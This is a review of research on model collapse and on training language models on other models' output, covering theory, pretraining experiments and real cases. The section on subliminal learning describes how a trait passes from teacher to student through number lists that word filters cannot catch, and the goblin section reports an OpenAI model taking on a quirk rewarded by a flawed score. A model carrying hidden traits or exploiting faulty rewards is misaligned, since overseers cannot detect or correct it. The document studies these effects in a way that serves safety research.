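The 2024 paper *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* introduced a distinction between "mitigated" and "prevented" degradation. Degradation is mitigated if quality levels off below that of the first generation, and prevented only if later generations are at least as good as the first.

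Later experiments confirmed the basic pattern for diffusion models. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that quality and variety fall quickly when each model trains only on images generated by the previous one. The paper interprets this as a shift from generalising to memorising, in which models increasingly reproduce their training images instead of creating new ones.

### How errors build up in diffusion models

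These experiments show that image models deteriorate, but not how much an error in one generation affects the model several generations later. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) derives this effect for loops in which a fixed share α of each training set is fresh real data and the rest comes from the current model. This α is a different quantity from the one in Shumailov's formula. The training data does not mark which examples are real.

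A diffusion model learns the "score", which gives the direction in which to change a noisy image to make it more probable. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and follows these directions step by step. Errors in the learned score can push the finished images away from the distribution of the training set.

The analysis measures the gap between two distributions by the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared relative error in the probabilities. If a model makes every probability either 10% too high or 10% too low, the divergence is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. Mixing the model's output half and half with real data reduces every relative error to 5%, and the divergence falls to a quarter of its previous value. In general,

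divergence after mixing = (1 − α)² × divergence before mixing

Training the next model then adds a new error, and Khelifa and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on its size. When score errors are small, the new divergence is roughly proportional to the total squared score error along the path from noise to image. The lower bound also depends on how much of that error is visible in the finished image, because some errors can cancel out along the way.

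Combining the two steps gives a running total in which older errors carry less weight. The weight of an error from m generations ago is multiplied by (1 − α)^(2m). The table shows the results for the three shares the team tested. The last column assumes that every generation introduces the same new error and that the errors simply add up.

| Fresh real data | Weight of an error after 1 generation | After 5 generations | Eventual total, relative to one generation's error |
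|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 35% | 5.3 times |
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 1% | practically 0% | 1.01 times |

In this simplified calculation, even 10% fresh data keeps the total error finite, though the total is over five times the error of a single generation. Khelifa and colleagues prove the discounted sum only up to constant factors and a bias term, and only when the score errors shrink fast enough that their sum over all generations is finite. They also prove that if the errors never fall below some fixed level, the divergence cannot disappear, however many generations pass.

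The theory also requires small errors in each generation and some fresh data, so it does not apply to the fully closed loops above. Small errors may be hard to achieve, because the number of training examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions in the data. Images may need fewer examples than this suggests, since they vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels would allow.

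The team tested the theory over 20 generations on artificial data with ten dimensions and five clusters. With 90% fresh data the clusters stayed stable, with 50% they spread somewhat but kept their structure, and with 10% they progressively dispersed. Images of clothing showed similar behaviour.

Finite sampling tends to remove variety, as in the narrowing bell curve, but errors in a learned score can scatter output into regions where real data is scarce. Checking only for falling variance would miss this damage.

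## How real data changes the outcome

Training each model only on the previous model's output destroys information, but commercial developers also have human text. The result depends on how they combine the two. Researchers mostly compare three arrangements:

- Replacement: each generation trains only on the latest model's output, and the developer discards everything older.
- Accumulation: the developer keeps the original real data and adds each new model's output to it.
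- Fresh real data: a fixed share of each generation's new data is real. The developer may keep or discard the older data.

### Retraining a single average

The simplest model is a single number, such as an estimate of the average height in a town. The first generation trains on the measured heights of a hundred people, and its estimate is off by some random error. It then generates a hundred heights scattered around that estimate, and the next generation trains on those.

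Under replacement, where each generation is trained only on the previous one's output, the second estimate has the first one's error plus a new, independent error of about the same size. The expected squares of these errors add up, so after ten generations the expected squared error is about 10 times the first generation's.

Under accumulation, the old data still average out to the old estimate, and only the error in the new batch changes it. In the second generation that batch is half of the data, so its error counts half. In the tenth it counts a tenth. The expected squared error after ten generations is therefore

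1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100 = 1.55

times the first generation's. However many generations follow, the sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.64.

*Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact error for accumulation when part of each new batch is real. The last column below comes from that formula. Every figure is a multiple of the first generation's squared error, and all batches are the same size.

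| Generation | Replacement | Replacement, 10% fresh real data | Accumulation | Accumulation, 10% fresh real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.6 | 1.55 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.3 | 1.63 | 0.78 |

Only the last column falls below 1. Accumulating data without adding fresh data limits the damage, but a developer would get a better estimate by ignoring the synthetic batches and using only the first hundred measurements. If every batch were real and the developer kept them all, the error would be 0.1 after ten generations and 0.01 after a hundred.

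### From an average to a language model

The same multiples apply to linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe proved this for replacement in 2024, and Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, extended their argument to accumulation. The first model learns from T real examples with d inputs each. Every later batch reuses those inputs, but the latest model supplies the answers, with random noise of variance σ² added. In generation n, the expected squared error is

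replacement: n × σ²d / (T − d − 1)

accumulation: (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n²) × σ²d / (T − d − 1)

With 10 inputs, 111 examples and a noise variance of 1, the first model's error is 0.1. By the tenth generation, the error is 1 if each generation's data replaces the earlier data, and 0.155 if the data accumulates.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might explain the advantage. The team tested this by analysing a version of replacement in which the synthetic dataset grows at the same rate. After n generations, the error is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n times that of the first model. This multiple reaches 2.9 after ten generations and has no upper limit, so enlarging the dataset at this pace slows the rise in error but does not stop it.

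The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the model's errors are random, and that the inputs stay real in every generation. For a language model, this would mean answering the same human questions each time, so the proof doesn't cover a model that gradually stops writing about rare subjects.

The team then trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories. After each generation, the newest model wrote a dataset as large as the original. These are the results for the smallest model, with 9 million parameters, converted to perplexity (lower is better):

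| Training data | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original stories (first generation) | 6.2 |
| Accumulation, fourth generation | 5.7 |
| Replacement with a growing dataset, fourth generation | 8.8 |
| Replacement, fourth generation | 10.9 |
| Replacement, tenth generation | 18.4 |

Models with up to 126 million parameters followed the same pattern. The gap was far wider at a lower sampling temperature of 0.3, which makes likely tokens even likelier. With replacement, perplexity then reached about 340 in the fourth generation and 19,000 in the tenth, while with accumulation it stayed below 6.

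The improvement under accumulation may have come from longer training rather than from the synthetic stories, because later models had more text to train on. In a run with a fifth of the stories, four generations of accumulation lowered perplexity from 12.9 to 9.8. Training the first model three times on the same real stories lowered it to 7.3 and took less computing.

The "real" stories were also synthetic, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them. The stories use a young child's vocabulary and probably contain few of the rare words and facts that repeated training loses first. In a separate test with photographs of faces, the error rose slowly even with accumulation, and the generated faces stopped including rare features such as glasses and accessories.

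### Why 0.1% synthetic data can still matter

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) study regression in *Strong Model Collapse* and find that even one synthetic example per thousand can stop larger training sets from improving a model.

Their model trains only once, on a mixture in which a fixed share of the answers comes from a flawed source. Suppose the true slope of a line is 2, but the source believes it is 3 and supplies 10% of the data. As the dataset grows, the fitted slope approaches 2.1, and more data in the same proportions will never bring it to 2. With far more data than parameters, the error that remains is

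(synthetic share)² × the source's squared error

For a synthetic share of 0.1%, this limit is a millionth of the source's squared error. Collapse is "strong" in this simple case because any synthetic share limits how far the error can fall, even if the resulting loss is tiny. A developer would notice the limit only after reducing all other errors to that level.

Both results can hold because they rest on different assumptions about the source of the synthetic data. In the accumulation proof, the sources are earlier generations of the same model. If every batch is larger, those earlier models are more accurate, and the error shrinks towards zero. Dohmatob and colleagues, by contrast, keep the source's error fixed while the dataset grows.

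The kind of error in language models' text determines which result applies to them. Larger datasets reduce random errors, but they don't change a page that a chatbot wrote in 2023 or remove later chatbots' shared tendency to overuse certain phrases.

Systematic errors also accumulate faster than random ones, because they push in the same direction instead of partly cancelling. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) gives an example in which new synthetic data replaces the old data in each generation and every refit adds a small bias. To avoid collapse in this example, the synthetic dataset must grow faster than the square of the generation number. If the errors were purely random, growth slightly faster than in proportion to the generation number would be enough.

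### Conditions for accumulation to work

Linear regression is an unusually well-behaved case. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, studied accumulation for a much wider class of models fitted by maximum likelihood. Their main conditions are:

- Small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in the probabilities.
- Different parameter values give measurably different distributions.
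- No model in the class treats as impossible something that another model in the class can produce.

If these conditions hold and every generation adds a batch of n examples, the model's error is very probably at most a constant times 1/√n, even after so many generations that almost none of the data is real. The batch size has to increase with the planned number of generations, but only very slowly, as a power of that number's logarithm.

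They also constructed models that break the first condition and collapse in the second generation. The real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the model can also place some probability between 2 and 3, partly in an extremely narrow spike. The first model fits very well but gives values above 2 a tiny probability. In roughly one run in five, at least one such value appears in the synthetic data. The next model can make that value look enormously probable by putting the spike on it, but this requires moving a substantial share of its total probability above 2. The resulting model is badly wrong even though half of its training data is real.

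Barzilai and Shamir describe these examples as artificial and argue that neural networks meet their conditions at least approximately. The second condition is doubtful for large networks, because many different parameter settings can produce nearly the same predictions. The proof may therefore not cover such networks, but that does not mean they would collapse.

Sampling temperature also matters. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves for a simplified model that sampling at low temperature eventually makes a single output dominate the dataset, even when the original data stay in it. According to the paper, its results still hold if a limited amount of outside data arrives in each round. The theorem concerns the long run. The TinyStories models avoided collapse at low temperature when data accumulated, but that experiment covered only four generations, and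 a quarter of the data was still original at the end.

Accumulation can also fail if developers select data before training. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) considers a procedure that ranks possible inputs by relevance and drops the lowest. If synthetic answers distort the ranking, the procedure drops inputs that matter, and no later training can recover them. Accumulation helps only if the relevant inputs still rank above the irrelevant ones in the combined data. A larger sample makes the estimated ranking more precise but cannot correct a ranking that the synthetic answers have reversed.

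### Fresh real data in every round

People keep writing, so the web also gains human text each year. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, analysed accumulation in which every new batch mixes fresh real data with output from the latest model. They prove that the model eventually converges to the true distribution. After t rounds, its distance from the truth is at most roughly proportional to

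1 / t^r

where r is the smaller of two numbers: the real share of each batch, and the rate at which the model would learn from purely real data. For an average, that second rate is 1/2. If at least half of each batch is real, the synthetic data barely affects the speed of learning, and halving the distance takes about four times as many rounds. If only 10% is real, r is 0.1, and halving the distance takes about a thousand times as many.

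Amin and colleagues confirm both the slowdown and the turning point at one half for averages with an exact calculation. Convergence at 10% therefore matters little in practice, because nobody will train a thousand times as many generations of chatbots.

The theorem by Wang and colleagues requires a learner that can handle both the real distribution and every mixture of real and synthetic data that arises in the process. It also assumes the fresh data is an unbiased sample of what the model should learn. If the human text has a constant bias, the model converges to the biased distribution instead.

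Amin and colleagues then turned to classification, where the standard method is to choose the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Suppose an email filter wrongly passes a certain kind of spam, and 60% of the labels in each later batch come from the filter. Most new labels for this kind of spam are wrong, so the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training data repeats the error. They prove that the standard method can stop improving once more than half of each new batch is synthetic.

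Other methods still succeed at any synthetic share short of 100%, although the proof doesn't account for how much computing they need. For estimating averages, too, giving the original batch extra weight works better than treating all batches alike when nearly all new data is synthetic. The developer has to know which batch each example came from, but not which individual examples are synthetic. For web pages, the crawl date could identify the batch.

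### One outside data point

In May 2026, Live Science reported that adding a single human-made data point can prevent model collapse even if all the other data is AI-generated. The study, published in *Physical Review Letters*, proves a narrower result. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), an earlier version of the study, covers exponential families, a class of simple distributions that includes coin flips, bell curves and Poisson counts. The result also requires a new outside data point in every round of training.

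Adding a little real data can keep an estimate from getting stuck without making it accurate. Suppose a model estimates how often a fair coin lands heads, and each round it trains only on a million flips that it simulated itself. The estimate eventually sticks at 0% or 100%. Adding one real flip per round prevents this, but according to the paper's formula for the long run, the estimate is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. With 100 real flips per round, it would typically be within about 3.5 percentage points of the correct 50%.

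Rare words disappear more often. If a word has a true probability of 1 in 1,000 and each generation consists of a million generated words plus one real word, the same formula implies that the word is missing from about 97% of generations. The model still produces more than one word, but it has lost most of the rare ones.

The result is also less relevant to chatbots because the drift is so slow. With a million simulated flips per round, the estimate takes on the order of a million rounds to drift all the way to one side, with or without the real flip.

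The mathematical result is still surprising, because one point among a million has almost no influence in ordinary statistics. In a loop, that point pulls the model slightly towards the truth in every round, while the random errors have no preferred direction. Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks operate under very different conditions and present the work as a starting point for studying them.

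### Models that train on one another

Most of this theory concerns a single line of models, but a web crawl collects text from many companies' chatbots. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network in which an arrow from one model to another means that the second trains on the first's output. In their setup, each round's training data replaces the previous round's.

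Some sources in the network are stable, meaning they never change, such as a human archive or a model trained once on real data and then frozen. Wu and colleagues prove that a model avoids collapse if every model that feeds into it, directly or through others, has a path back to a stable source.

Suppose company A trains each new model on a human archive, and company B trains only on A's output. Neither company's models collapse, although B never uses human text directly. Company C trains only on its own output, and its models collapse. Company D trains on the archive and on C's output, and its models collapse too, because C's growing errors keep entering their training data.

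The proof covers linear regression and, when the samples are very large, a broad range of other statistical models. If its conclusion extends to language models, a company's own supply of human text would not fully protect it from a badly degraded source elsewhere on the web. But no major developer is known to be in C's position. D could also filter out C's pages or keep its older data, and the network model allows neither.

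### What counts as collapse

Some of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues compare the definitions in use. For example, Shumailov and colleagues define early and late collapse, but their proof that the average error grows without limit matches neither definition.

In the height example, the squared error after ten generations of accumulation is 1.55 times the first generation's, and the dataset is ten times as large.

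| Meaning of collapse | Used by | Result after ten generations | Collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error grows without limit | Gerstgrasser and colleagues | It can never exceed 1.64 times the first error | No |
| The error is much larger than the same amount of real data would give | Wu and colleagues | It is 15.5 times as large | Yes |
| More training data no longer reduces the error | Dohmatob and colleagues | The data grew tenfold and the error rose by 55% | Yes |

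The last answer would change if "more data" meant larger batches instead of more generations, because the error would then fall.

Researchers also disagree about how to read the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded from their accumulation test on faces that keeping the original photographs only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argue that the error in that test levels off, so collapse did not happen. Both descriptions fit a model that gets worse and then stabilizes.

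Even if researchers agreed on a definition, they would still have to find out whether the errors in chatbot text are mostly random or systematic, and whether rare material is lost while the average error stays acceptable.

### Which setting is closest to the web

Replacement is the least realistic scenario, because developers such as the Olmo team combine old crawls with newer ones. Accumulation with fresh real data, as in the analysis by Wang and colleagues, is much closer to actual practice. If about half of new articles and two-thirds of new websites are still mostly human-written, the share of real data is at or above the turning point for averages. Learning is usually slower in more complicated problems, and under the theorem, slower learning lowers the share of real data needed. Runaway decline therefore looks unlikely at current levels of AI-generated text.

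Full accumulation is an imperfect match for real practice, because developers do not train on everything they have collected. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) let real and synthetic data accumulate but trained each generation on a subset of fixed size. Performance declined slowly instead of levelling off as it does under full accumulation. Real developers have more control, because they can favour older or better pages. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng (2025) reports that checking synthetic data can also prevent collapse, even if the checks are imperfect.

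A more serious difference is that companies train chatbots to write unlike the average web page, and people choose which answers to publish, whereas most of these theories treat synthetic data as an imitation of real data with random errors. The published text is more like the fixed, flawed source that Dohmatob and colleagues describe than like random noise. The likely result is a lasting tilt towards chatbot habits that grows with the synthetic share and that crawling more of the web will not remove.

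The theories also assume that the truth stays the same, so old data never goes out of date. A large archive from before 2023 might contain the right year for the Cape Orrin lighthouse, but a lighthouse that opened in 2025 has no pages from before chatbots. A model can learn about the newer lighthouse only from recent text, which has the highest share of synthetic content.

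## What language models take on from other models' text

Experiments with language models partly answer two questions that theory cannot settle: whether the errors in chatbot text are mostly random or mostly systematic, and what a model trained on that text loses first. Most of these experiments study text that developers generate on purpose, because researchers can then control how much of it a model is trained on.

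Developers use trillions of tokens of synthetic data. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of which came from rewriting web pages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents six open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, reports about 10 trillion. Four of those models trained on a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, so nearly half of it was synthetic.

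Developers produce this text in several ways. A model can rewrite an existing page as cleaner prose, a tutorial or a set of questions and answers. Models also write exercises. For K2-Horizon, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote 259 million programming tasks, and both it and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B worked through about 250 million mathematics problems. In distillation, a "student" model, usually small, learns from a larger "teacher". The student can imitate the teacher's finished text, or it can match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which provide more information than the single token the teacher sampled.

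### Rewritten pages and invented textbooks

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over a thousand models from scratch, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens of text. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote three kinds of text for the main synthetic datasets: Common Crawl pages rewritten as clear prose, pages rewritten as questions and answers, and textbook chapters made up from a few keywords. The team trained models on each kind alone and mixed with ordinary Common Crawl pages, then measured how well each model predicted text from 15 other collections.

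| Training data | Compared with Common Crawl alone |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | No faster |
| One-third rewritten pages | Reaches the same accuracy 5 to 10 times faster in long training runs |
| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |
| Two-thirds textbooks | Worse |
| One-third textbooks | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text was about 30%. For generated textbooks, it was often below 5% in the smaller runs. This is probably because a rewritten page keeps the facts of its source, while an invented chapter depends on what the generating model learned in training.

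Kang and colleagues interpret the textbook results as consistent with predictions of model collapse, and the results for rewritten pages as evidence that not all synthetic text is harmful. But their Common Crawl pages were unfiltered. Rewriting messy pages as clean prose improves the data partly as filtering would, so developers who already filter their data might gain less from rewriting.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, found that adding synthetic text improved results even compared with filtered web text alone. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. Training only on good web pages gave a score of 11.8 out of 100. Replacing half of those pages with synthetic rewrites of poor ones raised the score to 13.0.

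The team also compared four rewriting formats with DCLM, the best web corpus they tested, which scored 13.8.

| Format of the rewritten pages | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

In a further test, scores peaked when synthetic text made up 60% to 80% of the mixture, at least double the share that Kang's team found best. But Kang's team measured how well models predicted ordinary human text, while Niklaus's team mostly used tests that were closer to exams. Training on tables raised scores on one reading test by nearly 19 points. On HellaSwag, where models must pick the most sensible continuation of an everyday description, the model trained on tables scored 7.7, against 9.3 for the one trained on DCLM. Niklaus and colleagues warn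 that some of the gain may come from training text that looks like the benchmarks.

The choice of test may also explain a disagreement about SYNTH, a corpus made entirely of synthetic text. According to *It's All Training* (2026), a small model trained on web data gave no valid answers before post-training, and afterwards still scored at least ten points below the same model trained on SYNTH. In the comparison by Niklaus's team, SYNTH scored 10.0, well below DCLM.

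Neither large study found much benefit from using a bigger model to write the text. In Kang's experiments, a generator with 8 billion parameters beat one with 3 billion, but going up to 70 billion brought no further gain. Niklaus's team found that about 1 billion was usually enough. The models trained on this text therefore cannot have improved mainly by picking up a larger model's extra knowledge, and reorganising what a page already contains seems to matter more.

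Results from small models may not hold for large ones. Kang's team found that bigger models tolerated less synthetic text. K2-Horizon's developers compared three mixtures of training data and found that the best one for a model with 1.5 billion parameters would probably be the worst at 32 billion. Exercises helped small models quickly, but web text helped more as models grew.

### Less variety

When GPT-OSS-120B wrote programming tasks for *K2-Horizon*, 73% of them ended with "Good luck!", often followed by a rocket emoji. The developers deleted the phrase, but they describe repetition as the main difficulty in producing trillions of synthetic tokens. A model asked repeatedly for a programming problem tends to produce similar ones.

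To fix this, they varied the requests. Each one combined a programming concept with randomly chosen settings, such as the difficulty and one of 90 fields of application, giving about 66 billion possible combinations. They also attached a piece of real code for inspiration. Repetitive text compresses better, so they checked the result by measuring how far software could compress it. The final datasets compressed about as well as natural web text and code.

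Some models write much more repetitively than others. Niklaus's team examined 10,000 rewritten pages from each of several small models. Qwen 3 opened 7,619 of its pages with "Problem:", while SmolLM2 produced 1,897 different openings. In a smaller sample, Qwen 3 always supplied both a problem and a solution, but only 68% of SmolLM2's texts had a complete solution. Even so, models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. The team attribute this to the text's variety, but SmolLM2's own training had also included rewriting, which may be part of the reason.

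The experiments above cover one round of training. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023), Guo, Shang and colleagues fine-tuned a series of language models, each on the output of the one before, and found that variety in vocabulary, grammar and meaning fell from one generation to the next. The fall was steepest for creative tasks such as writing stories.

### Fluent text with wrong facts

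*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which models trained repeatedly on synthetic text kept writing grammatical, confident prose long after their factual accuracy had begun to fall. This is what one would expect from finite sampling, because every page contains examples of grammar, while an obscure fact may appear on only one. Someone who judged the later models by how well they wrote would miss the decline.

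The developers of K2-Horizon left most of their synthetic text unchecked, including the mathematics. They argue that a document containing "2+2=5" has one wrong token among thousands of useful ones, and that discarding every solution with a mistake would also reduce variety. This argument works well for scattered mistakes, which other documents outweigh, but is weaker for a mistake that the generating model makes every time. For example, if the model always misdates the Cape Orrin lighthouse to 1791, a thousand synthetic pages about it will repeat the error.

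Contamination doesn't always cause measurable harm. Myakala and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when they added synthetic text in their own fine-tuning test. But the test was small, and the synthetic text had not passed through several generations of models.

### When a model's answers become labels

Models also label data for other models, for instance by describing photographs or sorting comments. Taori and Hashimoto (2023) found in *Data Feedback Loops* that when such labels are added to the training data, a bias stays fairly stable if the model's labels occur in the same proportions as the labels it learned from, and grows if the model exaggerates those proportions.

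Suppose 60% of the cooks in a set of blurred photographs are women, and nothing in the pictures reveals the cook's sex. A model that always picks the more likely label will label every cook a woman. If half of all new labels come from this model and half from people, 80% of the cooks in the new data will be labelled as women. If the model instead labelled a random 60% of the cooks as women, the share would stay at 60%.

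The model that exaggerates is also more accurate. It is correct for 60% of the cooks, while the random one is correct for 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). A developer who selects models by accuracy alone would therefore choose the one that amplifies the bias.

Labels generated by models can harm later models even after the real labels are restored. Zhang and Chen repeatedly relabelled a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 measurements of gene activity, using each generation's model to label the data for the next. Standard methods for selecting relevant genes then chose increasingly different ones. Models that used those genes predicted worse even when trained on the real labels, because the methods had already discarded useful genes.

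### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of using goblins and gremlins in metaphors across several commercial models. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52%.

The main source was an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the automatic score meant to encourage this personality during reinforcement learning was higher for answers with goblins or gremlins.

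The developers applied that score only when the model used the Nerdy personality, but the habit grew by nearly the same proportion when the model wasn't using that personality. Some of the model's answers then became examples for later training. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

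The case shows that a quirk passed from OpenAI's own model output into its next model's training data. It doesn't show how strong this loop was, because OpenAI does not separate the effect of the reused answers from that of the original scoring. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the faulty score and filtered out examples with the creature words. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool.

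Users noticed this habit because goblins seldom come up in conversation. A slight preference for one side of an argument could spread the same way and would be much harder to notice.

### Traits passed on through unrelated text

A model can also pick up a trait from text that never mentions that trait, as Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In the standard experiment, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and train a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

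Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and student came from the same base model. Instructing the teacher to love owls slightly changes which numbers it generates. If the student starts with the same parameters, learning to generate those numbers also makes it more like the teacher in other ways, including in its preference for owls. In a different model, the same parameters have different functions, so training on the numbers should have little or no such effect.

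Skills can also pass between models this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained student models on its answers to unrelated requests. A student with the same base model as the teacher improved at counting letters, but stayed far below the teacher's 97.6% accuracy. A student with another company's base model scored 9.5%, about the same as before, although it could reach 80.9% when trained directly on the task.

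The condition about base models is less strict than it first seemed. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested many pairs of small models and compared each student with control students that had learned from a teacher without the preference. The last column gives the increase in the student's probability of naming the teacher's animal.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Typical increase among those students |
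|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

Preferences passed between unrelated models more often than chance would explain, but the effect was usually weak. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between larger models from the OLMo and Qwen families.

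Researchers also disagree about whether the effect would occur in ordinary training. Most of the experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. One student model named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 13% without one.

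In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) argue that LoRA does not create the effect. They trained student models on about 26,000 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. A student named the cat 87% of the time when they trained only the smallest possible LoRA addition, and 3% of the time when they trained all its parameters. With far more data, full training also passed on the preference. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer under full training.

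This kind of inheritance matters most inside a single company, where a new model may share a base with the older model that wrote some of its training data. Filtering that data for suspicious words would not help, because it contains none. Text collected from the web should carry much less of any one trait because it comes from many different models, whereas the students in these experiments trained on the output of a single teacher with a strong preference.

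### Learning from other companies' models

Models can gain knowledge from one another's text. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) considers several companies that share public data and also hold private data. Each company publishes its model's output, and all of them train on the combined output. If one company has medical records and another has legal documents, some knowledge from each collection can reach the other company's model without either company sharing its private data.

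In a mathematical analysis using linear regression, Vu and colleagues find that training on each other's output can correct models for gaps in their original data, but also pulls them towards a common average. In their experiments, language models likewise picked up concepts missing from their own data and became more alike on shared tasks. If chatbots become more alike in this way, a user who asks a second one to check the first would get a less independent opinion.

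### An error that started with a scanner

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a scientific technique. In an article for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced the phrase to scans of two-column papers from the 1950s. The software that converted the scans to text read straight across the page and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next.

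Decades later, the phrase appeared in English versions of Iranian papers. This was probably a separate mistake, because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique.

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had absorbed the phrase by giving them passages from the original papers to complete. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce it, but GPT-3 consistently did. The error persisted in later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The team consider Common Crawl the most likely source. By 2025 the phrase had appeared in about 22 papers, and publishers had begun to correct or retract some of them.

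There is good evidence that the phrase passed from scans into digital text and from there into models. It is harder to prove that a model introduced it into any particular paper, because the author could have copied it from an earlier article or produced it by mistranslation. Chatbots that treat the phrase as a real technique make further cases more likely, and later models may train on the resulting papers.

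### The loop through people

Chatbots also change how much people write for others to read. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) examines Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there had fallen by about 25% relative to similar forums that should have been less affected. These were Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and forums for mathematics, which ChatGPT then handled poorly.

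The decline affected experienced users as well as beginners, and the team found no clear change in the quality of posts. This suggests that the missing posts were not mainly simple questions that older posts already answered. Conversations that once produced public answers had apparently moved into private chats. The company that runs the chatbot may be able to train on those chats, but nobody else can, and other programmers cannot correct the answers.

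The remaining human text may also become less distinct from AI text. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues examined speech from hundreds of thousands of YouTube academic talks and podcast episodes. Words that ChatGPT uses especially often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common after its release. Some speakers were probably reading scripts written with a chatbot's help, but the increase also appeared in conversational podcasts, which suggests that people had adopted some of the words themselves.

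Writing with a chatbot's help can also narrow what people say. In an experiment by Padmakumar and He (2024), people wrote essays without help, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a later model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Only the essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than those written without help. This suggests that post-training, which GPT-3 lacked, caused the uniformity, at least for these two models.

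These changes weaken the protection that fresh human text offers in theory, because that protection depends on the text being unbiased. If people increasingly write like chatbots, a corpus of only human text could still contain chatbot habits. An AI-text detector could not solve this, because a person wrote the text.

### What continued progress shows

AI models have kept improving since chatbot text began to fill the web, which is strong evidence against a rapid general collapse. K2-Horizon's largest model ranked first or second among five comparable open models on most tests of coding and software tool use. Nearly all of its synthetic text came from models that had presumably trained on some AI-written pages, so several generations of reuse have already happened without obvious failure.

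Improvements in language models do not show that contamination with other models' text is harmless, because developers have added computing power, improved their training methods and selected better data, any of which could hide the harm. To measure any harm, someone would have to compare a current model with one built the same way from uncontaminated text.

The usual benchmarks are also poor at detecting the likely damage. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, but it does little to restore lost knowledge of obscure dates or unusual styles. Before post-training, the largest K2-Horizon model scored slightly lower than other models on general knowledge. This could reflect a loss of rarer facts, but those other models had already completed post-training, and some were larger.

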